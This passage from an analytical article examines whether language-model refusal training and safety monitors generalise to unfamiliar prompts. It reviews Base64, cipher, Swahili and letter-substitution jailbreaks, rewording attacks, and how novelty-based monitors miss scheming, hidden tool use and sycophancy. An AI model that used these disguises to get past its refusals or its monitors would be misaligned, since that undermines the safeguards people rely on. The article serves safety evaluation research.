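For perplexity, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the safe training conversations. For Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token, with the safe training conversations as the reference set. They then combined the scores:

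combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of *familiar* unsafe conversations caught. The table shows the share that each monitor caught when built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
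| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar conversations, so they overstate how well the monitors caught new failures. The guard model caught 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar sets, about a third of its rate on familiar ones. The averages below cover only these seven sets unless stated otherwise.

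Novelty scores raised that average by nearly eight points. The gain on jailbreaks was almost 24 points, but the monitor still missed more than 97% of the conversations in each of the two tool sets and the code set.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. Adding both scores to the larger Gemma 2 27B raised its average only from 32.9% to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this model with unsuitable settings. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters caught 29.9% with both scores, while one about twenty times larger caught 28.5% without them.

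A stricter threshold removes much of the benefit. When only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations could trigger an alarm, adding both scores raised the published average by 1.8 points. At the 1% limit, the paper's threshold comparison gives slightly lower figures than its main results (43.1% instead of 44.8% for Mahalanobis distance), so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

The guard model's own activations were more useful than those of the pretrained model it came from. Mahalanobis distance raised the average to 38.1% with the guard model's activations at the final token, but only to 32.1% with the pretrained model's. This fits the idea that how the tested model represents the input matters, since the guard model's verdict also comes from the final token. But the choice of tokens matters too, because Feng and colleagues got only 31.9% when they averaged the guard model's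 activations over all the tokens. They also compared these options on MOOD's own test sets. If that is how they chose the best one, its advantage may be smaller on failures nobody has seen yet.

In a simpler approach, Feng and colleagues asked a model trained only to follow instructions to rate how certain it was about whether a conversation was acceptable. Adding this rating to the guard score raised the average to 34.0%. A group of five guard models, whose disagreements might have revealed new cases, did slightly worse than one because their scores were nearly the same.

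### Short anomalies disappear in an average

In one MOOD conversation, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza, and the assistant runs a mortgage calculator instead. Only a few tokens are surprising, and the rest of the conversation, including the description of the calculator, is ordinary. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens, the ordinary ones dilute the effect of the surprising ones.

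Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, each with a probability of 1/5, so its perplexity is 5. If ten of the tokens become a hundred times less likely, the perplexity rises only to 5 × 100^(10/400), or about 5.6. If half the tokens become three times less likely, it rises to about 8.7. Flattery spreads through a whole reply, as in the second case, which explains why perplexity helped with sycophancy. But on the two tool sets, adding perplexity to the guard model reduced the share caught, from 0.6% to 0.1% on one and from 2.8% to 0.1% on the other.

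Lock prompt D has the same problem. As with embeddings, an evaluator could score short passages separately and keep the highest value. This may still miss D, because a plain question about a lock is not surprising language.

### Activations can hide what training never needed

Training a model to sort inputs into categories does not reward it for keeping information that doesn't help with the sorting. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing. The training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' activations overlapped with the cats'.

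Changing the distance formula can't fix this. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on larger image models' activations for both familiar and new images, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not fully separate the harder sets of new images from the familiar ones. Some of the error came from the formula, because it also counts directions unrelated to the novelty. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by over ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of new image made detection worse for others, so a developer would need to know in advance what kind of new inputs to expect.

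*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this overlap "feature collapse" and shows that constraining the activations during training can prevent it. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the loss of information is particularly severe when all the training data come from one domain.

Language models are pretrained on far more varied text, so a guard model probably keeps many distinctions that a small image classifier would lose. Feng and colleagues still found signs of collapse when they projected the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B onto the activations' main directions of variation. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, as did the sycophantic and controlling ones, while the tool and code sets lay further from it.

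Feng and colleagues conclude that Mahalanobis distance helped most with the sets far from this line, but that is true only of relative gains, where any rise from 0% is infinite. The share of insecure code caught rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, while the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. So a test set can look clearly separate in a plot and still produce few scores above the threshold.

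Other ways of modelling activations have not solved the problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors on models with deliberately odd behaviour, and the detectors worked well on some tasks. But the research organisation EleutherAI called one set of its results discouraging, because a model could behave in an unmistakably odd way without being reliably detected. Two methods more elaborate than plain Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as it did.

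Training on more kinds of failure should force a guard model to keep more distinctions. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of MOOD's seven kinds of failure to the training data and measuring what share of the seventh kind the guard model caught. With Gemma 2 9B, that share rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% for hidden tool use, but only from 0.0% to 1.9% for insecure code.

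Some of the improvement came from similar test sets, such as the two about tools. To account for this, the researchers trained six guard models, each with one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The single model trained with all six failures did much better than this group on scheming and hidden tool use, and about the same or worse on the rest. The comparison somewhat favors the group, because each of its models could wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. The gains on scheming and hidden tool use are therefore good evidence that variety in training helps, and the weaker results elsewhere do little to contradict this.

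### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

MOOD includes Swahili machine translations of 500 harmless conversations from the familiar data, such as a knock-knock joke about a banana. The table shows how often each monitor wrongly flagged these translations.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught, average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
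| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | about 38% | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance correctly flagged the Swahili conversations as new, but almost all of those flags were false alarms when treated as safety warnings. A detector doesn't have to react strongly to a change of language. Ganguly and colleagues trained one only on safe English text, and it transferred to more than 14 languages.

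Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the false alarms to 7.6%. So few examples can matter among tens of thousands because they raise the variance in the direction where Swahili text differs from the rest. Suppose 50,000 reference conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili text lies 100 units from their average in that direction, so D = 100. Adding 20 Swahili examples hardly moves the average, but it raises the variance to about 1 + (20/50,000) × 100² = 5. The distance then falls to 100/√5, or about 45. However far away the 20 examples lie, their distance in that direction can't exceed √(50,000/20) = 50.

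Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have confirmed that the unfamiliar conversations are harmless. The average share of failures caught stayed the same. But the calculation uses only the language, not the content, so the same 20 examples would make *harmful* Swahili conversations look more familiar too. MOOD has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so this problem would not appear in its results.

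Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting novelty and detecting errors are separate tasks. They define the scope of a model *f* as the inputs it handles correctly:

scope of *f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) is the correct answer for *x*}.

Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, but whether it is in scope depends on the particular model, so two models trained on the same data can make different errors on equally familiar inputs. In MOOD, the guard model alone wrongly flagged none of the Swahili conversations, although they were new. It missed 9.2% of the familiar unsafe conversations, and adding novelty scores hardly changed that rate.

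Guérin and colleagues measured the mismatch in image classifiers. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine kinds of new or altered images, and tested two networks on all 27 pairs. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. When the new images belonged to classes the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the new images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

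The 7% depends on how many new images there are. If a network misclassifies 70 of 1,000 familiar images and all 1,000 new ones, a perfect novelty detector finds 1,000 of the 1,070 errors, or 93%. With only 100 new images, it would find 100 of 170, or 59%. The mix of prompts should matter in the same way in a safety evaluation. If most prompts are familiar, they can account for most of the failures even when few of them fail.

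Detectors that were better at finding novelty were not always better at finding errors, so Guérin and colleagues recommend judging them by the errors they catch. They also recommend excluding training examples that the model gets wrong from the reference set. For one detector, this raised the share of errors found from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in false alarms. For refusals, this would mean excluding training prompts to which the model still gives the wrong reply.

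They also question whether "out-of-distribution" has a clear boundary. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the pictures became a different kind of data. They suggest that a set could be called out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition would be convenient for monitoring a deployed system, but it can't show whether refusals fail *because* prompts are new, since any test set the model failed badly enough would count as out-of-distribution, even one made entirely of training prompts.

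## Can a prompt be familiar from pretraining and new to safety training?

A model learns to read far more kinds of text than it learns to refuse, because its pretraining data are much larger and more varied than its safety training data. A prompt can therefore be ordinary by the standards of pretraining and still be unlike anything in the safety training data, which is also true of MOOD's test sets. Measuring a prompt's distance from both bodies of data gives four combinations, shown here with versions of the lock request:

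| | Near the safety training data | Far from the safety training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the pretraining data** | The request in plain English. The model should understand it and refuse. | The request in Swahili, if the model read plenty of Swahili in pretraining but saw refusals only in English. The model understands the request and may answer it. |
| **Far from the pretraining data** | The request followed by a meaningless string of symbols from an automated attack, if the developer added many such strings to the safety data. The model will probably refuse, and may also refuse harmless requests that contain such a string. | The request in a code that somebody invented for the test. The model can't read it, so its reply is useless but harmless. |

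A request is dangerous when the model can read it but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form. A request in an invented code is safe while the model can't read it, but it becomes dangerous if the next model can, even though neither the test nor the safety training data has changed.

### Where the idea came from

Wei and colleagues described this danger in 2023 and called it "mismatched generalization". Their main example was Base64 encoding. They encoded 32 harmful requests this way and sorted the replies by hand. The counts below are calculated from the proportions they report.

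| Model and form of the request | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain text | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 1 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-4, a simple letter cipher | 5 | 7 | 20 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, mostly failed to interpret Base64. GPT-4 could interpret it and answered a third of the requests. Even GPT-4 usually failed to interpret the letter cipher.

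The prompt's unfamiliar look explains only part of this. In the Base64 test, the model also had to write its reply in Base64. GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests when only the request was encoded, and two when only the reply was. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on the words it has already written, so an unfamiliar form of reply matters too.

They also had no access to these models' training data. They thought the safety data probably contained nothing like Base64, but they could not check, and they acknowledge that they confirmed the idea only indirectly.

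Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because a more capable model can read more kinds of text and safety training has to extend to each of them. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 would miss a harmful request written in it.

### An artificial language with a known gap

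*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of secret data by inventing a small language and training a model on it from scratch. Each input has two instruction tokens followed by 15 to 25 content tokens. Each instruction token stands for a rule that replaces every content token with another one, and the model has to apply both rules. Whether an input counts as harmful depends on the combination of instruction and content, just as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". In safety training, the model learned to output a null token, which represents a refusal, whenever the combination was harmful.

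The language has twelve instruction tokens, but safety training used only ten of them. Each of the two omitted tokens stands for the same rule as one of the ten. A harmful input with an omitted token is familiar from pretraining and has the same meaning as inputs that the model learned to refuse. Only the token itself is new relative to safety training.

This often got past the model. When the model was trained with direct preference optimisation, three kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, and the rate for the omitted tokens was between those two figures.

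To see why, Jain and colleagues compared the activations for each input with the average activations for safe and unsafe inputs, μ_S and μ_U:

τ = ‖*a* − μ_U‖ − ‖*a* − μ_S‖.

A positive τ means that the activations *a* lie closer to the safe average. Safety training separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs, and the researchers found the same separation in Llama models. In the artificial language, inputs from successful attacks had activations much like those of safe inputs, so safety training's change to the weights hardly affected them. The researchers analysed only successful attacks, so some resemblance to safe inputs is unsurprising. But the result does show that the failure was in triggering the refusal, since the model could still refuse.

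The experiment also suggests that embedding distance can miss attacks that are new to safety training. An embedding that captured meaning perfectly would put an omitted token at distance 0 from its twin and classify the attack as familiar, while a simple measure of word overlap would show that the token never occurs in the safety data.

### Changing the form and keeping the request

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, ran a controlled test on real language models. They rewrote text by replacing each letter with another according to a fixed, reversible rule. This keeps the meaning but produces text unlike any ordinary language. Most of their experiments used Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that already refused harmful requests. They taught it to read the rewritten text by fine-tuning it on about 33 million tokens,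 mostly from ordinary instruction datasets.

They also varied ρ, the share of the fine-tuning examples that paired a rewritten harmful request with an answer that complied. At ρ = 0, every example was harmless. The table shows how the model did on 100 school science questions and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, averaged over three runs.

| | Science questions correct, original text | Science questions correct, rewritten | Harmful requests answered, original text | Harmful requests answered, rewritten |
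|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 84.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ρ = 0 | 69.7% | 72.7% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 57.3% | 72.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 61.3% | 69.7% | 5.3% | 79.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't use the rewritten text for either harmless or harmful tasks. After fine-tuning on only harmless examples, it answered science questions about as well in rewritten form as in the original, but it complied with 40.3% of the rewritten harmful requests and 1.7% of the originals.

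The gap between rewritten and original requests was 38.6 percentage points at ρ = 0, 64.0 at ρ = 0.1 and 74.4 at ρ = 0.2. On a different test, which spreads the harmful request over three turns of conversation, the same model's gaps were only 2.66, 5.34 and 11.00 points. The smallest gap could be due to chance, because the reported percentages are consistent with 300 replies per condition, which would make 2.66 points a difference of eight replies.

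A higher ρ means more examples that teach the model to comply, so we would expect compliance to rise with ρ. The rise in either test therefore does not show that failures increase with distance from the safety data. The results at ρ = 0 are better evidence about newness, because there the model learned a new form of text without being trained to answer harmful requests.

Li and colleagues also checked several other explanations. The low failure rate on original text is evidence against one of them, that fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals in general. Another is that harmful requests are a different kind of task from exam questions. To test this, the researchers made a harmless version of each AdvBench prompt, for instance by changing an article on trafficking endangered species into one on protecting them. Across four models at ρ = 0.1, rewriting lowered success on the harmless versions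 by 0.7 to 4.4 points and raised compliance with the harmful ones by 51 to 64 points.

In the most convincing check, the researchers added examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, using plain text in one run and rewritten versions of the same examples in another. The model still complied with 38.3% of rewritten harmful requests after training on the plain examples, compared with 8.3% after training on the rewritten ones. Both runs taught the model to refuse the same requests, so the difference must come from the form of the text.

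Having the model first write out the request in plain English also reduced compliance, from 40.3% to 14.3% at ρ = 0, presumably because the request was then in a familiar form. A simple classifier trained on the model's middle-layer activations for plain text could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to about 0.80 on rewritten text. When the researchers copied some of the activations for the plain version of a request into the model while it was answering the rewritten version, compliance fell from 52% to 2%. The model still had the ability to refuse, as in Jain and colleagues' work with an artificial language.

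This is strong evidence that a model can learn to use a new form of text without its refusals carrying over. It is less direct evidence about pretraining, because the model learned the rewritten text through a short, deliberate round of fine-tuning. When a model learns a language in pretraining, it trains on a much wider range of text in that language, perhaps including warnings and refusals.

Li and colleagues obtained a smaller effect by putting harmless rewritten examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Compliance rose from 1% to 11% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Two later versions of Claude Sonnet gave no answer to prompts in this form, which the researchers attribute to filtering by the provider. A filter that blocks strange-looking text can prevent this kind of failure without detecting harm, but it will also block harmless uses.

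### When a model only seems to refuse

If a model gives few harmful answers to disguised requests, it may be refusing them or it may not understand them. The two possibilities are easier to separate if one writes the rate as a product:

share of requests answered = (share understood) × (share of those understood that the model does not refuse).

A model that can read 10% of the disguised requests and refuses none of them complies with 10% overall, the same rate as a model that can read every request and refuses 90%. The first model has no protection, and its rate could rise to 100% once it learns to read the disguise.

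This ambiguity affects *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and disguised by known jailbreaks. Encoding attacks were among the weakest, in a group with unsafe-response rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Role-play and template attacks reached 35.7%.

Maple and colleagues suggest that the low rates for encoding may reflect a capability threshold, an idea they credit to earlier research. A model below the threshold can't follow the disguised text, so it responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. Once a model can follow the text, the attack works unless safety training covers the disguise. The benchmark didn't test this, and the researchers say they can't use their results to distinguish it from other explanations for why some models did unexpectedly well under attack.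 The models might have recognised the attacks, or the automated evaluator might have failed to decode the replies.

The evaluator's errors make the figures still harder to interpret. It flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in a human-labelled set as unsafe. At that error rate, it would have flagged more than a third of all replies in the benchmark, but it flagged only 18.65% of the replies to disguised requests. The measured error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results.

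The evaluator would settle much of this with a simple control, disguising some harmless requests in the same way and checking whether the model can answer them. Wei and colleagues tried this with one harmless prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on it, which supported their view that the model did not understand the more complex attacks.

The control requests should be about as easy as the harmful ones, as another experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They tested the model fine-tuned at ρ = 0.1 on rewritten text with characters deleted or inserted. The deletion results matched what the threshold idea predicts. At a deletion rate of 5%, the model answered 59.7% of the science questions correctly and complied with 64.3% of the harmful requests, and at 40% both figures were below 1%. But at an insertion rate of 40%, it answered only 0.7% of the science questions correctly and still complied with 36.0%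 of the harmful requests.

Inserting characters keeps the original ones in order, so the model could probably still get the gist. The gist may be enough to write something harmful on the right subject, but an exam question requires the details. At an insertion rate of 30%, human readers judged 44% of replies to harmful requests and 40% of replies to matched harmless requests to be at least partly relevant. The harmless requests would have been a much better guide to what the model understood than the science questions were.

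### Measuring both distances

If the pretraining data are open, as they are for Olmo 3, an evaluator can search them for the prompt's n-grams. An index such as a suffix array makes this fast. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Each step of a search halves the part of the list left to check, so finding a phrase among Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 43 steps. The evaluator can record, for example, how often each five-word run occurs or the longest run the prompt shares with the corpus.

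The second method is to compute the prompt's perplexity under the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before post-training. With this method, a sentence that never occurred in the corpus can also score as familiar if it resembles many that did. Like other scores, perplexity needs a baseline, such as the perplexity of held-out pretraining documents of similar length.

Neither method directly measures whether the model understands a prompt. The Base64 version of the lock prompt probably appears nowhere in the pretraining data, and its perplexity may be high, yet a capable model can decode it. It is therefore worth supplementing either score by checking whether the model can answer a harmless request in the same form.

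The evaluator can use any of the usual measures to calculate a prompt's distance from the safety training data, but the choice of measure matters. A good multilingual encoder places the Swahili lock prompt close to the English one, which hides the difference in form that may let the Swahili prompt get past the safety training. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting one distance for meaning and another for form, such as the share of safety examples in the same language or encoding.

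The evaluator can then plot each prompt as a point, with base-model perplexity on one axis and distance from the safety data on the other. The 95th percentile for held-out pretraining documents and the 95th percentile for held-out safety prompts are reasonable places to draw the dividing lines. Marking each point by whether the model complied shows where the failures are. Here is an invented result for 1,000 harmful prompts:

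| Pretraining data | Safety training data | Prompts | Model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | 400 | 3% |
| Near | Far | 300 | 30% |
| Far | Near | 50 | 4% |
| Far | Far | 250 | 2% |

An evaluator who measured only distance from the safety data would combine the second and fourth rows and report that the model complied with 17% of the distant prompts. That figure is correct, but it averages prompts that expose a serious weakness with prompts the model may not understand. Adding more unreadable prompts to the test would lower the figure and make the model look safer.

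### Why one perplexity score can't do both jobs

A low perplexity score from the finished model can come from either pretraining or safety training, since the model has been through both. Comparing it with the base model's score, as Zhang and colleagues did to detect text unlike their fine-tuning data, separates the two. For safety training, though, this comparison has two problems.

Post-training contains much more than safety data, so a prompt may have become less surprising because the model saw thousands of harmless questions in the same style. To isolate the effect of the safety data, the evaluator needs two models that differ only in whether their training included that data.

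The second problem is that developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the replies, not the prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their open models this way. The model could then see a harmful prompt many times and learn to refuse it, while the prompt's perplexity barely changed. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the prompt was new to safety training.

### Safety material in the pretraining data

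Pretraining data and safety training data are not cleanly separated. Some developers deliberately put safety examples into midtraining, and web text can contain conversations in which other chatbots refuse requests. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* cites earlier work showing that base models can produce something like a refusal before any safety training.

A request could be far from the safety examples in post-training but close to a refusal that the model saw in pretraining. If the model refuses the request, it may appear to have generalised when it had already seen a similar case. When the pretraining data is open, an evaluator can search it for common refusal phrases, add the conversations that contain them to the safety reference set, and measure the distances again. If many test prompts are now closer to the reference set, the original distances were misleading.

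Such material could also make a model safer. If pretraining included refusals in every language and format the model learned to read, there would be fewer forms of text that it understood but in which it had never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues similarly proposed teaching human values from pretraining onwards, though mainly to deal with the conflict between refusing and following instructions.

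### Refusals that are themselves unusual text

The reply to a prompt can also be unusual. Models tend to refuse in a few fixed phrases. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to a sample of harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening among its replies to ordinary prompts appeared in only about 1% of them.

The paper argues that such a refusal is an "outlier" in the model's language, meaning that it has a low probability under the original model and hardly depends on what the user asked. To test this, the researchers measured Llama-3-8B's training loss on four kinds of reply to the same harmful prompts. A higher loss means the model assigns the reply a lower probability.

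| Reply | Loss |
|---|---|
| An unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 |
| A fixed refusal | 6.74 |
| A fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 |
| A natural reply written for the particular prompt | 1.23 |

If these are average losses per token, as is usual, the fixed refusal has a perplexity of about 850 and the natural reply has one of about 3.4. The model's loss on the fixed refusal was nearly as high as its loss on a sentence unrelated to the request. But the comparison used only four prompts, and the replies differ in length, which affects the average. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length, relevance and probability.

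The model learned to match fixed refusals almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. To test how well safety training lasted, the researchers next trained three models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, then on 10,000 harmless ones, and checked the models' replies to AdvBench after each stage.

| Model | Safety replies in training | Harmful replies after safety training | Harmful replies after further harmless training |
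|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural replies | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural replies | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural replies | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Natural replies did better at both stages for all three models, though safety still deteriorated badly in every case. Safety also tended to fall more when the replies had a higher perplexity under the original model. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 across all the results pooled together. The pooled correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation, so perplexity alone is a poor way to compare safety data across different models.

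These results suggest that a prompt close to both the pretraining data and the safety data may not be a safe case. The harmless training did not change the distance between the AdvBench prompts and the safety examples, yet the models answered many more of the prompts afterward. An evaluator who suspects this problem can compute the perplexity of the *replies* in the safety data, given their prompts, under the base model. Unlike the distance of a test prompt, this score describes the safety data, and a developer can compute it before training begins.

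## Does distance predict which prompts get past refusal training?

Each example in the safety training data also changes how the model replies to other prompts. Learning to refuse a request about picking a neighbour's lock will probably change the reply to a request about breaking into a car more than the reply to one about forging a cheque. Harmful prompts far from the safety data should therefore get past the model more often, provided that the distance reflects how much training on one prompt changes the reply to another.

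### How learning spreads from one prompt to another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe this spread with an approximation from earlier research. Suppose training takes one small step on a prompt *x* with the reply *y*. The model's log probabilities for the first token of its reply to another prompt, *x*′, then change by roughly

−η *A*(*x*′) *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*, *y*).

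The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. *G* measures how far the model's current prediction for *x* is from *y*, and *A* converts changes in the model's raw token scores into changes in log probability. The term that connects the two prompts is the kernel,

*K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*z*(*x*′) ∇*z*(*x*)ᵀ.

Here *z* denotes the raw scores, and ∇*z* measures how much each score would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Two prompts have a high kernel similarity when the same weights strongly influence the replies to both. Lu and colleagues consider only the first token because it largely determines whether the model refuses.

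The lock prompts can illustrate this with a model that has only two weights. Suppose it multiplies the first weight by the amount of English lock-picking vocabulary in a prompt and the second by how much the prompt concerns other people's property, then adds the results to get a refusal score. The training prompt has the values (2, 1), the harmless prompt B ("my own door") has (2, 0), and the Swahili translation C has (0, 1). In this model, the kernel is the dot product of these values, which is 5 for the training prompt with itself, 4 with B and 1 with C. A training step that raises the training prompt's refusal score by 1 therefore raises B's by 0.8 and C's by only 0.2. As a result, the model may wrongly refuse B and wrongly answer C.

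The effects of individual training examples on a prompt's refusal score add up over a training run. A thousand examples that each add 0.01 to the score raise it more than one example that adds 1, and harmless examples with helpful replies lower it. So the distance to the single nearest safety example may predict refusals poorly, even though it works well for finding duplicates.

Computing the kernel exactly is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so Lu and colleagues approximate it. They also derive a bound that connects it to the activations *h* and *h*′ of the two prompts at a middle layer:

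size of *K*(*x*′, *x*) ≤ *c* *h*′ᵀ*Qh* + a small remainder.

The constant *c* and the matrix *Q* depend on the model, and *Q* determines how much each direction in the activations counts. The bound assumes that the later layers stay fixed and that the model behaves almost linearly. Under those conditions, two prompts can hardly influence each other if their activations, weighted by *Q*, have little in common. Similar activations don't guarantee a strong influence, because the bound is only an upper limit. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out *Q*, so it may give weight to directions that have little to do with refusing.

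### Separating harmful prompts from their lookalikes

Lu and colleagues tested whether the kernel matters in practice by estimating it for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary instructions. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes was high and stayed fairly constant throughout safety training. As the models learned to refuse more harmful prompts, they also refused more lookalikes.

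The researchers then tried to reduce the similarity by adding a contrastive stage before safety training, which pushed apart the activations of 500 harmful prompts and 250 lookalikes from XSTest. For comparison, they trained other models without this stage but with the lookalikes in the safety training data. The table shows the results on OR-Bench, whose lookalikes were not in the training data, and on five sets of harmful prompts.

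| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 72% |
| | Lookalikes added to the data | 69% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34% | 95% |
| | Lookalikes added to the data | 53% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 59% | 93% |
| | Lookalikes added to the data | 59% | 91% |
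| | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 91% |

The contrastive stage helped all three models answer more harmless prompts with little or no loss of safety, as the kernel argument predicts. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But the stage also changed the activations in other ways, any of which might have helped. Kernel similarity fell afterwards, but the researchers measured this on XSTest lookalikes, which the stage had used for training. They also compared averages for groups of prompts, so the results don't show whether the kernel can identify the individual prompts that a model will get wrong.

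Influence functions, a related tool, use gradients to estimate how much each training example affects a chosen behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used them to select training examples for OLMo2-7B and then rewrote the replies. Rewriting the replies to favour refusal made the model refuse much more on several safety tests, but it also refused more harmless requests. Rewriting them to discourage refusal made it refuse much less on the safety tests. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that influence scores could identify data that made models more or less misaligned, but the highest-scoring examples differed between models. A gradient-based distance may therefore have to be recomputed for each model.

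### Moving away from a known request

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test on harmful prompts. They started from the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and tested models on about 1,000 natural rewordings of each. Some were close paraphrases, while others asked about the same subject in a different way. None relied on role play, codes or meaningless strings.

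For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate fell as the cosine similarity to the original request rose. At a similarity of 0.7, the rate was still close to 80% for the looser rewordings. There are two problems with concluding from this that a model is safer, though still not very safe, near its safety training data.

First, the researchers measured similarity to the original requests without knowing whether these were in the safety training data. They suggest that newer models may have trained on them, since GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-72B refused all 100. But a model can also refuse a request because it learned from similar ones. The assumption that the requests were in the training data is especially doubtful for GPT-3.5, the model in the graph. It answered 29 of them on the first try, and 40 at least once in 100 tries at a more random setting. These requests probably account for a good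 part of the 80%.

The second problem is how the success rate works. The paper defines the prompts allowed for an original request *x* as all natural prompts *x*′ for which

1 − cos(Enc(*x*), Enc(*x*′)) < ε,

where Enc is the embedding model. Demanding more similarity means lowering ε, which can only remove prompts from the pool. The usual success rate in the paper counts a request as broken if at least one of its rewordings works. Removing rewordings can't turn a failure into a success, so the curve has to fall or stay level even if similarity has no effect on the model.

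The effect can be large. If each rewording works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *m* works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

Suppose each rewording has the same chance of working, *p* = 1%, at every level of similarity. With 1,000 rewordings per request, nearly every request breaks. If only 160 of them meet the similarity threshold, 80% of requests break, and if only 20 do, 18% break. The share of requests that break falls steeply as the threshold tightens, even though close and distant rewordings are equally likely to work.

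Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike quantities, and this is a clear example. A fairer test would group the rewordings into bands of similarity and draw the same number from each band for every request. Measuring the share of individual rewordings that succeed would also work.

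Addepalli and colleagues report that share for their two kinds of rewording, but not for each level of similarity. On average, the close paraphrases were more similar to the original requests than the other kind were.

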